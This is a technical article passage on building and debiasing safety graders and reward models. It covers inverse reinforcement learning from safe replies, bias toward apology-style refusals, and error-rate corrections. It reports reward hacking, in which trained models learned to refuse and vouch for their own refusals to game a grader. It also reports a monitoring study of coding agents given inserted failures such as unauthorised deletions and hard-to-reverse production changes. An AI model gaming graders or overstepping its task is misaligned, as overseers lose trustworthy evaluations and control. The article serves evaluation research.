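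To test the reward models, Cheng and colleagues paired a curated refusal with a language model's reply to the same prompt, for 1,000 prompts in each category. The reward models scored the refusal higher in 91.1 per cent of pairs. Reward models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so in about 81 and 84 per cent respectively. However, the test counted the refusal as better in every pair, even if the other reply was safe. A reward model that only recognised the format of the refusals could have done as well. The training set also had 1,000 prompts per category, and they don't say whether the test used different ones.

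The inferred rewards worked for training. On StrongReject, a test that the researchers ran with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), a Llama model scored 0.81 with a conventional reward and 0.89 with the seven inferred rewards. A Qwen model scored 0.52 and 0.60. When the method also adjusted the rewards for each prompt's difficulty, the scores reached 0.94 for Llama and 0.88 for Qwen. The other three measures of harmlessness were refusal rates, which can't distinguish a model that has become safer from one that has only learned to refuse more.

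Using seven reward models instead of one raised the Llama score slightly, from 0.92 to 0.94, and increased training from about 100 to 120 hours of processor time.

### Rewards recovered from trained models

Demonstrations can also come from a language model already trained to behave safely. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using rewards from an automatic toxicity classifier. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' text.

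The researchers treated the trained model's non-toxic replies as demonstrations and the original model's toxic replies to the same prompts as negative examples. Their version of IRL fits weights to score each demonstration higher than its negative example by a clear margin, and it penalises wrongly ordered pairs more heavily. They then used the recovered reward to classify 500 new sentences, half of them toxic. It was right 84 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. Training drew on sentences labelled for toxicity, and the labels may have contributed to this accuracy.

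When the smaller model had learned badly from the classifier, the reward recovered from it was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A developer therefore can't use this method to get a good grader from a model whose own safety is in doubt.

The recovered rewards also show why each model needs its own threshold. For the larger model, non-toxic sentences scored 7.1 on average and toxic ones −18.6, so a threshold of zero would separate most of them. For the smaller model, the averages were 11.1 and 1.1. If the scores are normally distributed with the standard deviation Joselowitz and colleagues report, a threshold of zero would pass about 59 per cent of the toxic sentences. Even a single training run produced eight reward models that classified sentences about equally well but scored them very differently.

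Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, address this ambiguity with Bayesian IRL. They treat each pair of replies as a comparison that the detoxified model always wins, and apply the Bradley-Terry model. The pairs arrive in rounds, and the learner's belief after one round becomes its prior for the next, so an auditor can check whether the belief narrows. The auditor can also add irrelevant keywords to a prompt, which should make a sound reward model less certain, while one that relies on a shortcut becomes overconfident.

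The researchers report that training a model on the inferred reward reduced its toxicity about as much as training one on the original classifier. But no person judges any of the pairs, so the comparisons can't correct a flaw in the detoxified model. A narrowing belief doesn't prove accuracy either, since the two-feature grader's belief narrowed around the wrong value of v.

### Combining the two stages

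Nobody seems to have published a grader for safety tests built by inferring a reward from safe replies and then refining it with human comparisons, though one may exist inside a company or under another name. The procedure below is therefore a proposal. It combines steps that researchers have tried separately, and it may not work better than training a grader to imitate verdicts.

The developer starts by collecting safe replies for each type of harm, as Cheng and colleagues did. The replies should include harmless answers as well as refusals, so the writers need to know enough about chemistry or computer security to answer safely and usefully. Keeping the types of harm separate makes it easy to see which ones have too few examples.

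The developer then fits the first scorer with IRL. Each weight depends on how the writers' replies differ from the starting model's, so the best starting model is less safe than the writers but uses refusal wording just as often. For example, if it gives harmful help in 40 per cent of its replies and independently uses refusal wording in 80 per cent, u is −2.54 and v is zero.

A developer could get such replies by having an unsafe model start four-fifths of them with an apology, regardless of what the rest of the reply says. But this only works for habits the developer already knows about.

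Comparisons can then reveal some of the others. Each pair should differ in only one feature, because pairs that always change two features together may not correct a bias. The easiest way to make such pairs is to edit a reply. The developer can add an apology to a harmless answer, add the same apology to harmful help, or remove only the dangerous step from a set of instructions. For an agent's transcript, the edit can change when the agent stops. A few pairs should also contain replies to different prompts, to reveal any constant that the network has added to the reward for every reply to one prompt.

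What the developer asks the judges also matters. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a paper on medical advice, warns that people can prefer a response because it is clear, confident or well structured, even when it is less safe. The developer should therefore ask the judges which response is safer, not which they prefer, and let them answer that the two are equally safe.

The developer then trains the reward model on these judgements, keeping the safe replies in the training data so that the model doesn't forget what it learned from them. If most of the refusal bias is already gone from the starting model, this training takes far fewer comparisons than the 4,000 needed to reduce v from 1.39 to 0.19.

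The last step is to use human labels that played no part in training to set a confidence threshold, which determines which verdicts to trust and which to send to a stronger grader. For Jev, Lee and colleagues used 100 labelled replies, which they left out of all later tests. Jev's verdict depends on whether its probability of harm is above or below 0.5, and its confidence is the probability it gives to that verdict. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which at least 95 per cent of the trusted verdicts were right, which was 0.93.

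A hundred labels were too few to set a precise threshold. When a new version of Jev came out, the same rule would have lowered the threshold to 0.86 because of one or two replies, so Lee and colleagues kept the old value. A stricter threshold is safer but sends more replies to the stronger grader. In a larger test, Jev confidently passed 11.2 per cent of the harmful replies at a threshold of 0.93. Raising it to 0.99 cut that to 1.9 per cent, but 63 per cent of all replies then had to go to the stronger grader.

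Rare types of reply need deliberate sampling. In the two-feature example, about 4 per cent of the writers' replies apologise and then help, so a random sample of 100 would contain about four, hardly enough to choose a threshold that catches them.

### Repairing a reward after training

A grader that passes this procedure may still misjudge some type of reply, and retraining it could introduce new errors. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to maintain a reward model over time, much as engineers maintain software. They presented it in a track for new ideas at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents.

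The proposed reward model learns directly from expert examples, without the usual alternating between training the reward model and training the policy. It measures how typical a behaviour is of the experts, and a separate, adjustable function turns this measurement into a reward. Because the reward model doesn't depend on a particular policy, developers could inspect it, edit it and reuse it with other AI systems.

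A repeated cycle of checks would then improve the reward model. Programs search for behaviour that it scores wrongly and group similar errors so that an expert doesn't have to review each one. The expert confirms the errors, and the developer patches the reward model, perhaps by adding corrective examples. Other programs then attack the patched version and run regression tests, which check that it still handles known good behaviour correctly. The patch takes effect only if it passes these tests and the expert approves it. To correct the refusal bias, a patch might lower the score of harmful replies that open with an apology, and a regression test would check that plain refusals still pass.

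The only demonstration so far is a toy example in three dimensions, where the cycle finds and corrects one region with a wrong reward. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge a trade-off that could make real graders harder to repair. Methods that compare each new case with stored examples are easy to correct in one region, but often generalise poorly to complex data. Deep networks generalise better, but a correction can damage what they learned elsewhere.

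Typicality is also a risky starting point. If most of the experts' replies apologise, the first version of the reward model will favour apologies because they make a reply more typical. The proposal allows for negative examples, which would help if they apologised just as often. Otherwise the automated checks have to find the bias, and they are more likely to find it if somebody has already written down that an apology should not raise a reply's score.

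## Finding and repairing the bias left in a grader

Some language models apologise more often than others. If a grader misses some of the harm in responses that contain an apology, a model that apologises often will look safer than one that rarely does, even if the two do equal harm.

### Two equally harmful models

Suppose a developer tests two language models on 1,000 prompts, and each gives 40 harmful replies. None of Model A's harmful replies open with a refusal, but half of Model B's do. The grader catches 80 per cent of the harmful replies that don't open with a refusal but only 30 per cent of those that do, and it wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe replies.

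| Replies flagged | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful help | 32 of 40 | 16 of 20 |
| Harmful help that opens with a refusal | 0 of 0 | 6 of 20 |
| Safe replies | 48 of 960 | 48 of 960 |
| Total | 80 | 70 |

Both totals are far too high because the grader's false alarms outnumber the harmful replies it catches. The totals also differ by 10, although the models are equally harmful.

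There is a standard correction for a grader's errors, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for graders. If people have labelled some replies, the developer can estimate the grader's catch rate and false-alarm rate, and then

true share of harm = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

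For Model A this gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 4.0 per cent, which is right. If the developer uses the same error rates for Model B, the result is (0.07 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 2.7 per cent. Model B then seems to do a third less harm than Model A, up from an eighth less before the correction. The formula works for Model B only with its own catch rate, which is 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent.

With 1,000 replies per model, a difference of 10 flags could be due to chance, and a careful developer would say so. With 10,000 replies per model and the same proportions, the 95 per cent interval for the corrected difference is about 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Because that interval excludes zero, the larger test would make the developer more confident of a difference that doesn't exist.

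### Why developers share error rates

Using one model's error rates for another reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose people label 1,000 safe replies and 100 harmful ones. The corrected figure for Model A is then 4 per cent, give or take 1.8 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, even if the grader scores an unlimited number of replies. If people had instead labelled 1,100 randomly chosen replies from Model A, the figure would be 4 per cent, give or take 1.2 points, without using a grader. When harm is this rare, labelling replies to correct the grader is worthwhile only if the developer can reuse the labels for many models.

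Lee and colleagues show that reuse is safe if the grader's verdict depends only on whether a reply is really harmful. Refusal wording breaks that condition, and Fiedler (2026) studies the consequences in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The correction divides by J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a weak grader, which has a low J, magnifies any mismatch between the models. J is 0.75 for Model A and 0.50 for Model B.

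Fiedler tested this on exam questions with known answers, where graders judged whether replies were correct. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts wrongly put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49.

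The warning signs were weaker in mathematics. The two models were practically tied, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. With shared error rates, Gemma still appeared 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. So a developer can't justify sharing error rates just because they found no difference in J.

The safest method in Fiedler's tests uses labelled replies from each model separately. It starts with the share of replies that people marked correct in the labelled sample, then adjusts that share based on how the grader's verdicts differ between the whole test and the sample. If the grader is poor, the method gives its verdicts little weight. In biology, the method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at about 14 or 15 points.

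A developer who already knows which style causes the bias can correct for it with less work. Suppose 480 of Model B's safe replies also contain refusal wording. The grader flags 30 of the 500 replies with refusal wording and 40 of the 500 without it. Correcting each group with its own catch rate gives (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.25 = 4 per cent and (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 4 per cent, so the false difference disappears. However, dividing by 0.25 multiplies the sampling error by four. With only 500 replies, the estimate for the group with refusal wording is 4 per cent, give or take 8 points.

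### Checks that reveal the bias

Most developers check a grader by its overall agreement with human labels held out from training. In the example, the grader agrees with people on 94.4 per cent of Model A's replies and 93.4 per cent of Model B's. Neither figure means much, even though both look acceptable, because a grader that passed every reply would score 96 per cent.

The bias shows up when the developer separates the harmful replies by style. With 50 deliberately collected harmful replies of each style, the catch rates would be about 80 per cent and 30 per cent, each give or take 11 to 13 points, so the difference between them would be clear.

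The developer should also separate the results by type of harm, because an average across types can hide disagreement about one of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language-model graders mostly agreed about replies involving violence. But when the replies involved advice in regulated fields, one grader, Claude Haiku, rated most of them unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all.

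If the grader returns a probability of harm, the developer can also check whether it is calibrated, meaning that 30 per cent of the replies given a probability of 0.3 are harmful. This check also needs to be done separately for plain and apologetic replies. Suppose the grader gives 0.3 to 100 plain replies, of which 20 are harmful, and to 100 apologetic replies, of which 40 are harmful. The grader looks perfectly calibrated across all 200 replies, because 30 per cent are harmful, but it overestimates harm in the plain replies and underestimates it in the apologetic ones.

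Harmful replies that begin with an apology may be harder to catch because they are milder, and separating the replies by style doesn't rule this out. We can test for this by adding an apology to a harmful reply, changing nothing else and grading it again. Any change in the verdict must come from the apology.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as graders. They added a sentence of apology and refusal to the start of a reply and asked each grader whether the original or the altered version was safer. The right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of 97 per cent for the apologetic version, and GPT-4o had one of 83 per cent. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, while Command R had a net preference of 49 per cent for the original.

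In a more realistic test, the graders compared replies from two different language models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's replies. That changed the model's win rate by up to 15 points. These graders date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes may not hold for current ones. Graders that agreed more with people were not reliably more resistant to the apology, so high agreement doesn't show that a grader is free of this bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if 80 per cent of the safe replies in a labelled set contain an apology, a grader can agree with people by detecting apologies, and measuring agreement on that set can't reveal this.

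### Retraining on altered pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used altered pairs both to measure biases and to remove them through training. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate that feature. Rewriting can change other things, such as tone, so they had the result rewritten again without the feature and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair.

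The graders were four reward models and three general language models. Across all five features, their preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models' preferences did so more than half the time. The general language models chose the flattering answer in about 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

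The training data partly explains this bias. When one of two answers used lists and the other didn't, people chose the one with lists 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon the figure was only 54.4 per cent, yet the trained models strongly favoured answers that used it. A reward model can therefore amplify a mild correlation in the comparisons into a strong bias.

To repair the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, added an exaggerated form of it to the losing answer, and trained the reward models to prefer the winning answer.

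| Disagreement with people | Change after retraining |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | 22.8 points lower |
| Jargon | 17.1 points lower |
| Length | 3.4 points lower |
| List formatting | 4.7 points higher (12.6% to 17.3%) |
| Flattery | 3.8 points higher (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Average | 6.9 points lower (39.4% to 32.5%) |

Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The gain was partial, and bias got worse on two of the five features, lists and flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. The reward models had favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery less than people did, so training them to penalize both moved them further from human preferences.

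The two-feature grader shows why this kind of training overshoots. The equivalent training would repeatedly compare a harmless answer with harmful help that has an added apology, and the harmless answer would always win. The two replies differ in both harm and refusal wording, so each comparison lowers u and v by the same amount. With a learning rate of 1, v falls from 1.39 to zero after about 40 comparisons and keeps falling, to about −1.6 after 1,000. If a developer had set the cutoff for "unsafe" at −1, the grader would now flag every plain refusal.

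Pairs that differ only in the apology and are labeled "equally safe" don't have this problem, because they stop changing v once it reaches zero. That label is right for refusal wording in the example, but it would be wrong for lists, because people did like them somewhat.

### Removing a bias after training

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found biases in all five reward models they tested, four of which were at or near the top of a public ranking. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. On questions that a reward model could otherwise get right, it preferred a reply that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. The models also favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models, though these correlations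 were mostly weak.

Their results on length suggest that repairing a bias can introduce the opposite one. An older model preferred long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that preference, preferred short ones and sometimes rejected a long correct answer in favour of a shorter wrong one.

Fein and colleagues then tried a repair that involves no retraining. Just before a reward model computes its score, it represents the reply as a long list of numbers, h. The method takes examples with and without a feature, averages h over each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that stands for the feature. The repaired model computes its score from

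h − (p · h) · p,

which is the same list with everything along that direction removed.

In the two-feature grader, h is the pair of features. If the examples differ only in refusal wording, the direction is refusal wording, and removing it sets v to zero while leaving u at −2.94. If the developer instead builds the direction from plain refusals and plain harmful help, the two groups also differ in harm, so the method removes part of the grader's information about harm. A plain refusal and plain harmful help then get the same score, −0.78.

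The method has a similar limit in real models. It reduced the biases about length and uncertainty, and for some models the bias about answer order. In the older model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent with the length repair and stayed at 70.1 with the uncertainty repair. But Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce the models' agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing their agreement with right ones, apparently because the models represent both in much the same way.

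The amount of the direction to remove also varied between models. One model needed the whole direction removed to improve how well stated confidence matched correctness, but in another, full removal cut the correlation between the two from 0.35 to 0.13. A developer therefore has to test the repair on each grader. Fein and colleagues didn't test refusal wording. It could be easy to remove, like length, or difficult, like agreement. Many refusals are the safe reply, so a grader may represent "refuses" and "safe" in nearly the same way.

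### Language models as graders

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 general language models as graders on 2,904 transcripts of AI agents writing software. The researchers inserted failures, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions, into real sessions, and each grader rated the severity from 1 to 10.

The graders ranked the transcripts fairly well. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference ratings, where 1 means an identical order. But some graders were consistently harsher than others, which matters when a developer sets a threshold for alerts. In one transcript, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug also ran a full production pipeline and changed data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference rating was 8. GPT-5.5 gave it 7, Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2. If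 ratings of 7 or above raised an alert, only GPT-5.5's rating would have raised one. In another transcript, an agent saved an access token that was public by design. The reference rating was 2, but GPT-5.5 gave it 7, which would have raised a false alarm.

Averaging repeated ratings from the same grader helped little, because this cancels random variation but not bias. Averaging ratings from different companies' models worked better. Errors were strongly correlated among Claude models and among GPT models, so two graders from one family tend to miss the same things. The best pair improved only slightly on the best single grader, from 0.90 to 0.91, and Apollo Research chose that pair using the same data that produced these scores.

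The reference ratings also came from language models. These models were told which failure had been inserted, and the researchers agreed with their ratings in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. Still, if the reference models share a bias with the graders, that bias would look like accuracy. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, where they trained a small model to combine ten graders' scores. In their simulations, the model coped with consistently harsh or lenient graders and with moderate random noise in the training labels. Systematic distortions in the labels did more damage, so combining graders doesn't remove the need for unbiased labels.

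Telling a grader about a bias may not fix it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 graders follow the definition of safety in their instructions. One altered definition declared every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another declared any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even neutral information. On a set of 779 prompts, the graders should have changed more than 15 per cent of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5 per cent. Leaving out the definition made almost no difference to their accuracy, which suggests that they had been using their own definitions instead of the one provided.

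Most of the graders correctly applied a definition that said only ball sports were unsafe, so they weren't simply bad at following instructions. They also changed more than twice as many verdicts when the researchers kept the altered definitions but removed the word "safety" and asked for class 1 or class 2. A developer whose grader favours refusals could try neutral labels too, defining class 1 as replies that give usable harmful help. Alloula and colleagues warn that a grader that adapts more easily is also easier to mislead.

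Writing out its reasoning doesn't protect a grader either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues from Meta and Yale trained small graders to imitate a large one, gpt-oss-120b. Some gave only a score, and others reasoned first. After this training, the two kinds differed much less in how often they agreed with the large grader, but a difference appeared when the researchers used them as rewards to train language models. Language models trained with the score-only graders earned ever higher rewards from the small grader while the large grader's ratings fell. With the reasoning graders, the large grader's ratings rose as well.

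When the researchers read the replies behind this apparent success, they found that the language models had learned to decline the request and then vouch for their own refusal. The large grader gave these replies high scores, although its instructions included a rule against replies written to win high scores. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, did the same. On a creative-writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 scores, a model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. So after training against one grader, a second grader from another company isn't a sufficient check, whereas a person who read 20 of these replies would have noticed the problem.

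### Repair, restart or report

Adding comparisons makes sense when the grader shows a bias on altered pairs that people who didn't write the demonstrations judge to be equal. After each batch, the developer should repeat the altered-pair test for every feature, including those that were fine before, because the bias on lists and flattery got worse in Bharadwaj and colleagues' repair. If the gap between the two catch rates stops shrinking, more comparisons of the same kind probably won't help.

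The best way to decide whether to discard the first stage is to train a second reward model on the same comparisons but without the demonstrations, then compare the two models on held-out labels for each style and type of harm. If the second model is at least as good in every category, the demonstrations aren't helping. On Batrineanu's balancing-pole task, for example, agents did better without the flawed demonstrations.

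Retraining the two-feature grader without the demonstrations takes far fewer comparisons than the 4,000 needed to outweigh the writers' habit. 200 comparisons between refusals and harmless answers would determine v to within about 0.3, and another 200 between harmless answers and plain harmful help would determine u to within about 0.4. A real grader has thousands of features, and the demonstrations may be its only evidence about some rare kinds of harm, so the reduction in comparisons will be smaller and the control more important.

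Sometimes neither repair is worthwhile. The bias may be hard to separate from something the grader needs, as agreement with the user was. The judges may disagree about the right score. Or the developer may need to compare a new result with last year's, which isn't possible with a changed grader unless somebody regrades the old replies. In these cases the developer should measure the bias and publish it with the result. Fiedler advises reporting the grader's error rates for each model with their intervals, saying whether the models share them, and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between models.

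For Models A and B, such a report would give the 80 and 70 flags, the catch rates of 80 and 30 per cent, and the number of labels behind each catch rate. It would also note that Model B includes refusal wording in half of its harmful replies, and that both models have a rate of 4 per cent after correcting for the grader's errors on each. If the developer had no labels for Model B, they could report its 70 flags but couldn't call it safer than Model A.
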